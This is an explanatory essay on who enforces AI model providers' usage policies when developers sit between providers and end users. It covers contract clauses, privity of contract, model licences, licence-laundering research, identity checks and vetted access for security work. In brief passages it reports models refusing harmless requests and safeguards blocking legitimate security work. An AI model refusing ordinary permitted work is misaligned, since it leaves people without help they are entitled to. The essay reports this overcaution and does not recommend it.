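# Who enforces AI usage policies when developers stand between model providers and users

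## The chain from model provider to end user

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules on how people may use their models. These rules, usually called a "usage policy" or "acceptable use policy", typically ban things like fraud, harassment and malware. But many people who use these models never open an account with the company that made them. They use another business's product, which sends their words to the model and returns the answer. This leaves open who enforces the rules against these users.

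A model provider is a company that makes a model and offers it to others. An application developer is a business that builds a product on someone else's model, and an end user is a person or organisation that uses that product. Any business between the model provider and the end user is an intermediary, and there can be several.

### A tutoring app and its suppliers

A company might sell an AI tutor to schools. When a student types a question about fractions, the company's software adds instructions to explain the method without giving the answer. It sends the whole text to a model through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to the model and receive its replies. The reply returns to the student through the company's software. The student has a login from the school, the school has a contract with the tutoring company, and the tutoring company has an account with the model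 provider.

Real products follow this pattern, often with extra links. Thinkverse, an AI tutor, forwards each student message to OpenAI's API and states that it sends no student profile or class-roster data with it. Thinkverse also uses Anthropic's model Claude, which Google hosts on Thinkverse's behalf, so that chain runs from Anthropic to Google Cloud to Thinkverse to the student. Wayground, which uses models to write and assess classroom questions, uses a gateway company called Portkey to route requests among its model suppliers. Khan Academy's *Subprocessors Overview* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many companies. All five are listed for "AI-enabled features", so a school could not tell from the list whose model answered a particular question.

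At the other end of the chain, Khan Academy's *Services Order for Reach Cyber Charter School* binds the school to Khan Academy's own terms and to an addendum for Khanmigo, its AI tutor. A school that buys directly from Anthropic has a contract with the company that wrote the usage policy, and Anthropic's data terms for schools require the customer and its users to comply with that policy. With an app in the middle, the model provider's rules must pass through at least two contracts, with clauses that require each party to hold the next one to them.

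Customers often reach a model through a cloud platform. Amazon's cloud business sells Claude to enterprise customers through a platform called Bedrock (Fortune, 2026), and Google also resells Anthropic's models, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Both companies own stakes in Anthropic. According to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on a confidential prospectus that Reuters obtained, 11% of Anthropic's revenue ran through the Amazon and Google platforms in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. At the end of 2025 the two platforms were also responsible for collecting 60% of what customers owed Anthropic, and Anthropic warned that a dispute there could hurt its cash flow even where it has its own contract with the customer. A customer may therefore agree to one company's terms but pay another company. Revenue is only a rough guide to how many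 end users a cloud platform reaches, since spending by a bank that uses Claude for its own staff is counted the same way as spending by an app with a million students.

### What a usage policy is

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) defines an acceptable use policy as a policy from a model's developer that determines how people can or cannot use the model. "Foundation model" is a common name for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks. The policy lists forbidden content and purposes. It binds people because the company writes it into its terms of service or into the copyright licence for the model. It also allows the company to punish violators, for instance by limiting how many queries they can send or by banning their accounts.

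A model's refusals are distinct from enforcement of the usage policy. When Claude or ChatGPT declines to write a phishing email, it does so because of its training or because a separate filter screens the output. Klyman calls the rules behind such behaviour a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model does, whereas a usage policy governs what the user does. Model providers train with the usage policy in view, but a model's behaviour does not always match it. A model can produce something the policy forbids, and the user has still broken the rule. It can also refuse something harmless, an error that Anthropic measured when it tested Claude 3. Many companies also train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text.

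A usage policy overlaps with law but is not itself law. Most policies forbid illegal uses in general terms, but they also forbid many legal ones. Some, for example, ban using a model for political campaigning. Breaking such a rule is a breach of contract, and the usual penalty is loss of access. A ban in the published policy does not settle what every customer may do, because model providers sign separate contracts with cloud platforms and other distributors. Klyman found it unclear how far those contracts alter the published rules.

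### Klyman's survey of 30 policies

Klyman gathered the policies of 30 model providers as they stood in April 2024. Nineteen of the providers were based in the United States, and 12 released the weights of their main models so that others could download and run them. Klyman went through each policy line by line and listed 127 distinct prohibitions. Disinformation or misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, and privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children each appeared in 21. Far fewer policies mentioned political content (nine), medical advice (eight) or weapons (seven). Only four mentioned plagiarism, which a school might well consider most important. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the prohibitions, while the policy of Writer, a smaller company, contained 14.

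The figure 127 probably overstates how much the companies disagreed. Klyman gave two policies the same code only where their wording was nearly identical, so a policy with one broad ban on harmful use scores low even if it covers the same conduct as a long list of specific bans. But some of the differences were real. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly prohibited political campaigning with their models, while Google and Meta did not.

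Klyman's more important finding is that model providers alone decide what counts as acceptable use, and they rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. China is a partial exception, because the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek repeated state guidance on subverting state power and harming national unity. According to Klyman's earlier post, also called *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, ten leading companies all published their restrictions in 2023, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they did so.

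Later work shows little sign of improvement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and information on how people use the models was among the scarcest. The index covers far more than enforcement, and the low score is more informative than the drop because the scoring criteria and the set of companies changed between the two years. The rules also still vary. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the terms for Llama 4, Gemma, DeepSeek, Qwen and Stable Diffusion. All five prohibit harm or infringement, lawbreaking and deception, but they differ on other uses. For example, DeepSeek also prohibits military uses, and Gemma prohibits sexually explicit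 content. Google has terms for the Gemini API, wider terms for its APIs and a separate prohibited use policy for generative AI, and *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) reports that users struggle to know which apply.

### Five jobs of enforcement

Suppose a student gets the tutoring app to write abuse about a classmate. Nearly every policy in Klyman's survey forbids this. Enforcing the ban involves at least five jobs, which different parties may do.

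1. Setting the rule. The model provider wrote the ban on harassment. The tutoring company and the school may have rules of their own on top.
2. Admitting customers. The model provider or a cloud platform decides whether the tutoring company gets access, the tutoring company decides which schools to sell to, and the school hands out the logins.
3. Detecting violations. Somebody, or somebody's software, has to notice the abusive text among a great many ordinary requests.
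4. Imposing sanctions. The model provider can suspend the tutoring company's account, which would cut off every school it serves through that model. To close one student's account takes the tutoring company or the school.
5. Hearing appeals. If the text was in fact dialogue for a school play about bullying, the student needs someone to tell, and that person needs the power to reverse the decision.

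When a company runs its own chatbot, it can do all five jobs itself. When it offers its model through an API, the jobs are divided among several organizations. Klyman notes that, besides single queries, a model provider then has to worry about people generating forbidden material in bulk and about whole services built on its model that break its rules. The basic difficulty is that the company that wrote the rule deals with the student who broke it only through other companies and schools.

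Bargaining power is also unequal. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) points out that a large provider depends only a little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for the core of its product. The provider can therefore dictate terms and withdraw the service. This gives it strong leverage over the tutoring company, but it can influence the student only through that company.

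### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point along a supply chain past which a given party cannot see. Each party generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn, but beyond that it may not know who is involved or where the data goes. The horizon differs from party to party and limits what they can see in both directions along the chain. A model provider may not know in what settings people use its model, and an application developer usually has no access to the model's inner workings and little information about how the provider trained and tested it.

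*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain as a graph in which each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow from each component to whatever someone builds from it. If the builder of a component knows only the components up to *m* arrows back, any connection further back is a "hidden interaction" to that builder. Most builders know the components they used directly, some know one layer more, and few know the whole graph.

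Each organisation along the chain can add its own instructions to the text the model receives, and *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each can see only the text it added. When the tutor gives a strange answer, the school sees the answer, the tutoring company sees the answer and its own instructions, and both may be unaware of what a party further up the chain added.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach much the same conclusion from a legal perspective in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. No one has all the relevant information, because model developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, and users know their own purposes but may not know about those failures. They also include the "recipient", someone who is affected by the AI's output but had no part in producing it, such as the classmate in the tutoring example. Usage policies seldom treat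 recipients as a party.

The supplier lists that Khan Academy and the other education companies publish extend how far a school can see up the chain, to two steps. They don't help a model provider see down the chain. For that, Cobbe and colleagues suggest checking who customers are and what they intend, as banks do, and using technical monitoring to detect misuse, but they expect these measures to reveal only one or two steps. That estimate may be too low for what users write, though about right for who they are. Thinkverse, for example, sends OpenAI the text of every message that OpenAI's model is to answer, from a student two or three steps away, but leaves out the student's profile. A model provider in such a chain could therefore have the text of an abusive message without knowing who wrote it.

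### How common and how long the chains are

Hopkins and colleagues state that most modern AI systems no longer come entirely from one organisation. They give the example of a healthcare app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One company trains the language model, a second adapts it and builds the app, and two hospitals supply the data. That makes four organisations, not counting whoever supplies the computing power.

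*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identifies 37,472 ties among 4,520 actors. The team ran web searches on 36 model providers for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, then used a language model to extract every relationship between two parties from the resulting news stories, press releases and company posts. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 actors, which the team reduced to 4,520 by removing rarely mentioned names and other unsuitable entries. The team also checked 50 relationships by hand and found that 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and four could not be traced to a working source.

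One chain in the data runs from OpenAI to Microsoft to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which obtained OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud. If ByteDance put those models into a product, its users were three steps from OpenAI. Counting only ties in which one party supplies another, the map shows 311 direct ties for OpenAI and 852 "two-hop descendants", its measure of downstream reach. For Anthropic the figures are 236 and 924. These figures can include chains that don't carry a model. For example, OpenAI may supply Microsoft with a model while Microsoft supplies a hospital with file storage, and the hospital would still count. The safer conclusion is that chains of two or more steps are ordinary for the large model providers, although nobody has measured how many there are.

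The map also shows that, among the 1,204 companies with ties that concern models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of the relationships, regardless of how much money each involves. A change in one large provider's usage policy can therefore affect a very large number of application developers at once. Coverage is weakest near the end user. Cen and colleagues started from model providers and relied on public, mostly English documents, and they acknowledge that they miss private deals. Their search would probably miss a charter school's order for an AI tutor, and the analysis deliberately excludes individual people, such as the student who uses it.

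## How contracts and licences pass the rules down

A model provider usually has an agreement with the application developer and not with end users, but it can use that agreement to make the developer responsible for what users do. Pass-through terms are clauses that require each party to hold the next one to the rules. A company that lets anyone download its model may have no customer agreement, in which case it relies on a copyright licence.

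### OpenAI's clauses on end users

OpenAI's services agreement covers its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. In the May 2025 version, the main provisions on end users are clauses 3.2 (responsibility), 3.3 (forbidden uses), 13.2 (indemnity) and 14.1 (damages). OpenAI updated the agreement on 1 December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. All four clauses probably remain. In April 2026 the US government's purchasing agency approved a version for federal agencies that repeats 3.2, 3.3 and 14.1 word for word. That version omits the indemnity, but an addendum to it deletes any term that would make the government indemnify OpenAI, which suggests that the ordinary agreement still contains such a term.

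Clause 3.2 makes the customer, meaning the application developer, responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what end users do through its application. The agreement defines an end user as any party who uses that application, so the student in the tutoring example counts even though a school stands between the student and the tutoring company. The clause makes no exception for users who lied at sign-up or for users no reasonable check would have caught.

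In clause 3.3, the customer promises that it "will not, and will not permit End Users to" use the service in ways that break the law or OpenAI's policies. The promise also rules out violating other people's rights, letting minors use the service without a parent's consent, and getting round safety measures. This clause brings the usage policy into the contract, because the agreement lists that policy among the "OpenAI Policies" that the customer accepts.

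The agreement does not define "permit". On a narrow reading, a customer permits a forbidden use only if it approves of the use, or knows about it and lets it continue. On a broad reading, a customer permits any forbidden use it fails to prevent. A tutoring company that screens every message but misses an abusive one has broken its promise only on the broad reading. The narrow reading seems closer to ordinary English. It also gives clause 3.2 a separate purpose, since that clause covers all activity, whether or not the customer knew of it.

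OpenAI's ordinary agreement doesn't list the steps a customer must take to avoid "permitting" abuse. Its addendum for FedRAMP, the US federal security programme for cloud services, requires API customers to run moderation tools, make outside users log in before they can write to the model, and notify OpenAI of notable spikes in severe abuse. It is much easier to decide whether a customer has done these things than whether it has "permitted" abuse.

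The usage policy that applies to an OpenAI customer may not be the one on the company's website. For a customer with a signed order form, a later update generally has no effect until the next order or renewal, unless the law requires the change or the customer adopts a new feature. Two developers could therefore be working under different usage policies on the same day. If the contract documents conflict, the order form prevails and the usage policy comes last, so OpenAI can agree to change its published rules in a private contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* openly allows similar changes for certain government customers, if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

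### Who pays when someone sues

Clause 13.2 contains an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a third party brings legal proceedings related to the customer's application, "Customer Content", or use that breaches the agreement, the customer must defend OpenAI and pay what OpenAI owes, including reasonable lawyers' fees.

A developer could have to pay for a claim about its application even if nobody broke a rule, because the claim only has to relate to the product. The agreement also defines "Customer Content" as both the input and the output, so the developer protects OpenAI against claims over text that OpenAI's own model generated. In the November 2023 version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the equivalent clause mentioned only the input.

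OpenAI gives an indemnity in return, but mainly against claims that its services infringe intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend this indemnity to output that API customers use or distribute. A customer loses that protection if it or its end users knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to infringe, or if they disabled or ignored the relevant filters.

Clause 14.1 deals with losses that OpenAI or the customer suffers directly from the other's breach. Normally neither side can claim indirect damages, which include lost profits. The clause makes a few exceptions, including for a customer's breach of clause 3.3 and for OpenAI's breach of its security commitments.

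Clause 14.2 limits the effect of the exception for 3.3 on developers by capping each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees or indemnities, but breach of 3.3 is not among these exceptions. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) reproduces the same list from the January 2026 text.

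Suppose a developer has paid OpenAI $30,000 over the past year and knowingly lets a user run a scam. OpenAI spends $20,000 investigating and loses a contract that would have earned it $200,000 in profit. The exception in 14.1 lets OpenAI claim the lost profit as well as the cost of the investigation, but the cap limits the total to $30,000 unless the developer's conduct amounts to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Arguably it does here, because the developer knew about the scam. Now suppose a victim of the scam also sues OpenAI and wins $500,000. The indemnity covers the whole sum, with no cap, which makes it by far the larger risk for most developers.

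### Why a contract binds only those who made it

All of these clauses apply to the customer and put no duty on the end user, because a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Lawyers call this rule privity of contract.

In a 1915 British case about tyres, the rule stopped a supplier from enforcing a pass-through term. Dunlop sold tyres to a dealer called Dew, which promised to keep to Dunlop's list prices and to obtain the same promise from the traders it supplied. The department store Selfridge gave Dew that promise and then sold below the list price. Dunlop sued Selfridge, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claim because Selfridge had made its bargain with Dew and Dunlop had given Selfridge nothing in return. A model provider is in roughly the same position as Dunlop. It can enforce its agreement against the developer, and the developer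 can enforce its own terms against the end user, but the provider cannot enforce the developer's terms against the end user.

The law has since relaxed part of the rule. In California, whose law governs OpenAI's agreement with most customers outside Europe, an outsider can enforce a contract that the parties expressly made for that outsider's benefit. But two parties still generally can't impose a duty on a third person who hasn't agreed to it.

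OpenAI's agreement also excludes any intended third-party beneficiaries, so the student cannot use it against OpenAI, and the classmate whom the student abused cannot sue the tutoring company for breaking clause 3.3. Under the agreement, the customer is not OpenAI's agent, so when the tutoring company signs up a school, it contracts only on its own behalf.

A model provider could get a contractual claim against end users in two ways. It could make them accept its terms directly, as it does in its own products. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) form a contract between Anthropic and the individual user and include the usage policy. Or it could require developers to write terms that name the model provider as a beneficiary with the right to enforce them. OpenAI's agreement requires neither. It also does not require developers to copy the usage policy into their own terms, though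 a developer that leaves it out will find it harder to argue that it did not permit a violation.

The provider can still refuse service without any contract, because it runs the servers. Having few contractual rights against end users therefore matters most when the provider wants compensation, or a court order to stop someone who has already moved to another account.

### Anthropic names the end user, xAI disclaims the relationship

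Anthropic's policy addresses a wider group of people than OpenAI's agreement does. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, expressly including people who use other companies' products built on Claude. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, this version took effect on 12 November 2026. It may mainly clarify the earlier policy, since ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* describes the September 2025 version as already applying to people who came through resellers or "passthrough" access.

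A company can't create a contract with people merely by describing them in a document. Read literally, the policy gives duties to a shopper who asks a shoe store's Claude-based assistant about sizes, but American courts generally ask whether a person had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them. The shopper may have had no notice. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but says the disclosure need not identify Anthropic or Claude. A developer can therefore comply fully with the policy without its users ever learning that Anthropic is involved.

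Anthropic's terms are stricter on the customer. Its *K12 Terms*, for schools, provide that "Customer and its Users" may use the services only in compliance with the usage policy, and its federal terms use the same words. The customer accepts this condition on behalf of users who have not signed anything. If a user breaks the policy, Anthropic can hold the customer to it without having to prove what the customer "permitted".

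Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also require a business that gives its staff Claude accounts to tell them that Anthropic's usage policy applies. An employee who is told this and keeps using Claude has arguably accepted the policy, so a direct claim against the employee is more plausible than one against the shopper.

The two companies also divide the cost of lawsuits differently. In the clause that ConductAtlas reproduces from Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer indemnifies Anthropic against third-party claims related to its own or its users' inputs, or to their use of the services in violation of the usage policy and certain other restrictions. Unlike OpenAI's version, the clause does not separately cover claims about the customer's application, and it does not mention output. If a developer's product harms someone without a violation or a problem in the input, the developer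 would owe OpenAI an indemnity but might owe Anthropic nothing. Because the terms define "users" broadly, Anthropic can ask the store to cover the cost of a shopper's violation, even though it may be unable to sue the shopper.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, does not try to bind the end user at all. In its enterprise agreement of April 2025, xAI (2025) lets customers give end users access but denies that this creates any direct contract between those people and xAI. The customer remains responsible to xAI for each of them. If the order form allows those end users to build products of their own on the service, the people who use those further products count as end users too. The customer's responsibility can therefore run two steps down the chain, to people whom it has never dealt with.

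xAI probably loses little by disclaiming the relationship. It gives up a doubtful claim against people it would struggle to identify, and it gains a defence if one of them argues that xAI owed them something under a contract. Anthropic's wording leaves a direct claim possible. In everyday enforcement, though, all three companies depend on their power over the customer.

### Phishing emails from a marketing app

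Suppose a small company sells an app, built on OpenAI's API, for writing promotional emails. A user signs up under a false name and asks for messages in the style of a well-known bank, telling customers to "confirm" their passwords. The user sends the messages to 5,000 people, and one of them loses $8,000.

Two contracts exist. The user accepted the marketing company's terms, and the marketing company accepted OpenAI's services agreement. If the marketing company's terms forbid fraud, the user has broken the first contract. The user has not broken the second, having never been a party to it. (Clause 8.1 of OpenAI's agreement does refer to an end user who "violates the Agreement", but this can only mean someone who does what the customer promised not to permit.)

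Phishing is illegal, so it falls under clause 3.3 whatever the usage policy contains. Whether the marketing company has broken its contract with OpenAI depends on what "permit" means. If the company had received complaints about this user and done nothing, it permitted the phishing on any reading of the word. If it ran a sensible filter and the user disguised the bank emails as a template for a training exercise, it has a good argument that it did not permit the phishing.

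| Who acts | Against the user | Against the marketing company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Has no contract to enforce | Can limit or suspend API access for a breach, seek damages in arbitration, and claim indemnity if the victim sues OpenAI |
| Marketing company | Can close the login and claim for breach of its own terms | Not applicable |
| Victim | Can sue for fraud, which requires no contract | Cannot rely on clause 3.3, and would need a claim under general liability law |

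Clause 8.1 also lets OpenAI ask the customer to suspend an offending end user's account. If the customer is slow to act, OpenAI may close the account. It can do this for an employee's account in a company's ChatGPT workspace, which OpenAI hosts. It can't close a login to the marketing app, because that login is on the marketing company's system. If the marketing company doesn't suspend the user, OpenAI has to restrict the company's API access, which also affects innocent users.

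The victim might sue OpenAI because it has more money than the other two. OpenAI could then pass the cost to the marketing company under 13.2, even if the company had done everything right, because the claim relates to its application. The marketing company could claim against the user if its own terms include an indemnity, but the user gave a false name and may have no assets. The developer will therefore often bear the loss. If the developer is a start-up with little money or insurance, OpenAI will bear some of it, because the start-up can't pay the full indemnity.

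If the same app used Claude, the user would also have violated Anthropic's policy, which explicitly bans phishing. That violation would be enough to make the marketing company owe an indemnity, without the broader ground in OpenAI's agreement. Anthropic could also suspend the company's API access without liability if it found a security or compliance problem, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Whether Anthropic could sue the user for breach of contract would depend on what the app had shown the user at sign-up. If the app used Grok, xAI's own agreement would rule out such a suit.

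The answers change again if the customer can negotiate. If a federal agency had built the email tool, it would owe OpenAI no indemnity. Under the government addendum, the agency would instead give assurances, including that its applications will not lead to third-party claims against OpenAI. If that assurance proved false, OpenAI would have to use the federal disputes process, and the cap of twelve months' payments would apparently apply, because the exception to the cap covers indemnities but not broken assurances. OpenAI also could not suspend the agency simply for breaking the usage policy, though it could still act in a "Security Emergency", which the agreement defines broadly enough to cover phishing. Under the addendum, the agreement binds the government as customer and end user, but not government employees in their personal capacity.

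A marketing start-up probably has to accept whatever terms OpenAI sets, as Cobbe and colleagues would expect. But the federal version of those terms shows that OpenAI gives up its broadest protection when the buyer has enough bargaining power and procurement law conflicts with it.

### When the licence is the only tie

Some companies also release their models' weights. Once someone runs the weights on private machines, the company cannot control their use by suspending API access or inspecting requests. It has only its licence, a copyright owner's permission to copy a work on stated terms.

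Unlike OpenAI's services agreement, a licence can in principle restrict people who never agreed to it, because copyright holds against everyone. Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright. If the licence permits copying only by people who respect the use restrictions, those restrictions apply to each person who copies the file, so Dunlop's difficulty does not arise.

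The writers who sued Anthropic over pirated books in AI training did not need a contract with the company, because their claim rested on copyright. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

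It is disputed whether model weights have authors in the way books do. US copyright law protects works of human authorship, and a training run automatically sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. If nobody owns a copyright in those numbers, nobody needs permission to copy them. The licence then works only as a contract, and under the doctrine of privity it binds only those who accepted it. Defenders of these licences reply that people choose the data, the design and the training method, and that these choices may be creative enough to count as authorship. They also point out that a company can bind the first downloader by contract if it makes people accept the terms before they get the files. However, that contract doesn't bind someone who gets the weights from that downloader.

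Even if a model's copyright is valid, a user who breaks a rule about use may not infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that *World of Warcraft* players who used a program to play the game automatically, against its terms, broke their contract but did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. The ban had too little connection with copying or the other rights that copyright reserves to an owner. DeepSeek's ban on military use looks vulnerable to the same argument.

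Other decisions favour the licensor. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another US appeals court let the creator of free model-railway software pursue a copyright claim against a company that had ignored the licence's attribution terms. Jewitt and colleagues report that a court in Milan held that a company lost its permission when it failed to comply with a common open-source licence, so its commercial distribution became infringement. These cases show that free licences can have legal force, but the terms at issue concerned how people credit and redistribute a work. To enforce a ban on surveillance, a company would also have to persuade a court that permission to copy a model ends when someone uses it for a forbidden purpose.

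Violators can also be hard to find. Supporters can fairly answer that many licences work without lawsuits, because large companies have lawyers who read them and would rather choose another model than take the risk. Rights holders can also go after file hosts. In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books. But these approaches depend on cautious companies or visible hosts, so they do little to stop a fraudster with a copy on a private computer.

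### The "license laundering" study

A developer is unlikely to respect restrictions that it never hears about. Jewitt and colleagues tested how often people keep licence terms when they build on one another's work. They define "license laundering" as removing or replacing the rights and obligations attached to something as it moves through an AI supply chain.

The researchers traced chains from a dataset to a model trained on it, and then to an application that uses the model. The datasets and models came from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and the applications from GitHub, where developers publish code. The researchers matched models to datasets using the information that model publishers enter on Hugging Face. They found applications by searching GitHub for code that calls each model, then used a scanning tool to read each application's licence label.

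This produced 294,012 possible chains. The team removed models that no application used directly, then chains with licence labels it could not classify. That left 232,270 chains, built from 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. The team sorted the labels into seven categories. "Permissive" licences allow almost any use. "ML Licenses", such as OpenRAIL and the Llama Community License, are the group that typically bans particular uses of a model. "Copyleft" and "Sharealike" licences require people to release what they build on similar terms. The other three cover restrictive Creative Commons licences, such as those barring commercial use, works in the public domain, and cases with no clear licence.

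In 62.3% of the chains, at least one link had no declared licence. A missing licence usually means that the owner has reserved all rights, yet 88.8% of chains with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a declared licence. Most of these transitions from dataset to model came from a few popular datasets, with the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounting for 89.5%. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, reached 1,709 applications.

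The other 87,639 chains had a known licence at every link, so the team could check whether the terms carried through. In 37.5% of them, at least one category of licence disappeared. Permissive licences on datasets reached the application 95.1% of the time, while every category that imposes real obligations did so less than 7% of the time. Sharealike, for example, was the dataset's category in 15,678 chains and reached the application in 739 (4.7%).

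For usage policies, the step from model to application matters more than those end-to-end figures, because that is where a model provider's restrictions must reach the application developer. Applications kept an ML License in only 4.2% of those transitions, and in 77.9% they carried a permissive label instead. Of the 321 applications that had a known licence and used StarCoder, a code-writing model with an ML License, 314 carried a different type of licence. Copyleft licences were kept more often at this step, in 39.0% of transitions, perhaps because software developers have dealt with copyleft for decades and have tools that check for it. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who face terms they can't satisfy tend to choose a permissive label or leave the licence out.

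The 4.2% figure probably overstates the loss. The label on a GitHub project normally describes the project's own code. If an application downloads StarCoder from Hugging Face during installation, the model still comes from a page that displays its own licence, whatever the application's label. Jewitt and colleagues treat an application that integrates a model as a derivative work that should inherit the model's terms, which is debatable. They also measured labels rather than conduct, so a developer who dropped the label may never have put the model to a forbidden use, and one who kept it may have ignored the terms.

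The sample is also limited. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, and the study could trace only those. It concentrated on popular models and datasets, and it counted vague labels such as "other" as unknown, which may inflate the 62.3%. These limits don't make it likely that developers reliably pass on use restrictions. Someone looking only at the application will seldom see that the model inside it came with a list of banned uses, and Jewitt and colleagues found no tool that would warn them.

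Copyright still applies when a label is missing. If the weights are protected and the restriction is enforceable under copyright law, the owner can act even against a developer who relied in good faith on the wrong label. A contract claim is much weaker because that developer never agreed to the original terms. Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need downstream compliance to add contractual terms or gated access, which requires people to get approval before downloading. Both require the model provider to deal directly with the people who want the model and decide who gets access.

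## Admission: identity checks, resellers and unauthorised access

Model providers can turn a customer away before answering any requests, but they ask most customers for very little information. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* describes the usual sign-up as an email address, a credit card and an API key (a secret code that ties each request to an account). VOVE ID sells identity checks, so it benefits from making existing checks look weak, but OpenAI and Anthropic do ask for identity documents only in certain cases.

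A valid payment card reveals little about who is paying, and it may be stolen. Anthropic bans stolen payment methods, automated sign-ups and new accounts opened to escape a ban. Customers also may not give anyone, including end users, access that breaches Anthropic's policy on supported regions, or help a banned person or organisation regain access. A tutoring company can follow the rule on regions fairly well, because it knows which schools it sells to, but it could not reliably follow the rule on bans unless Anthropic told it whom it had banned.

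### What an identity check establishes

OpenAI introduced verification for organisations in April 2025, blaming a small minority of developers who deliberately misused its API. The check required a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI may also ask a business for its legal name, address, registration number and intended use of the models, and compare the answers with official records.

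Anthropic began similar checks in April 2026. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, plus registration details from organisations. Persona, an outside contractor, collects and holds the images. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried the companies would keep their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and does not copy the images, though it can open the records at Persona, for instance to review an appeal.

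These checks establish that a real person is behind the account and, for a business, that the company exists. They are probably most useful for making bans last, because a banned developer can get a new email address in a minute but would need somebody else's passport to verify again.

Identity checks establish almost nothing about the customer's own users. If OpenAI checks the passport of a tutoring company's director, it learns nothing about the students. The company's description of its intended use helps a little, but it covers the product, not what a particular student will type. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called OpenAI's check a "baby step" and told IT Brew that anyone who thinks a front-door lock is enough has a false sense of security.

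Customers can use OpenAI's API without passing the check, and those who fail keep the access they already had, so verification mainly controls who gets particular models and features. OpenAI does not manually override a failed result or explain the decision further, although some applicants can retry or appeal. At Anthropic, people who have used up their attempts can contact the company through a help form.

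### Special access for security and biology

Both companies require much more from customers who want to do sensitive work, and mostly forbid them from giving their own users access.

Security testing is the clearest case, because code that tests a network's defences can also break into the network. Safeguards on the ordinary models therefore block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes those safeguards for approved applicants, at three levels. Defense Access covers tasks like analysing malware and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems, for organisations with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers testing critical systems such as power grids, with a limit of 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The usage policy still applies in full at every level.

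Applicants for the higher levels must show evidence that Anthropic can check independently. A testing firm might point to an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, but a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has internal security controls, such as background checks on staff. This is weaker evidence, because a careless applicant may believe its controls are better than they are.

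Approval covers only the organisation's own security work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers. A testing firm can apply to use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. A company can also apply to sell a defensive product if its customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can write prompts. An approved firm that serves customers without permission can lose its access.

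OpenAI sets nearly the same limit. Its Daybreak programme (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber) has a "Blue" level open to adults and organisations and a "Red" level for approved organisations. Neither allows resale, embedding in another product or access for a customer's own users. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outsiders to a separate partner programme. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission.

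OpenAI gave a reason for this caution in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). When developers reach its models through third-party platforms, it may see less of the user, the user's environment and the purpose of the request. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" so that it would not decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves. That aim conflicts somewhat with its caution. A small security company whose product lets customers question the model may be legitimate and still not qualify.

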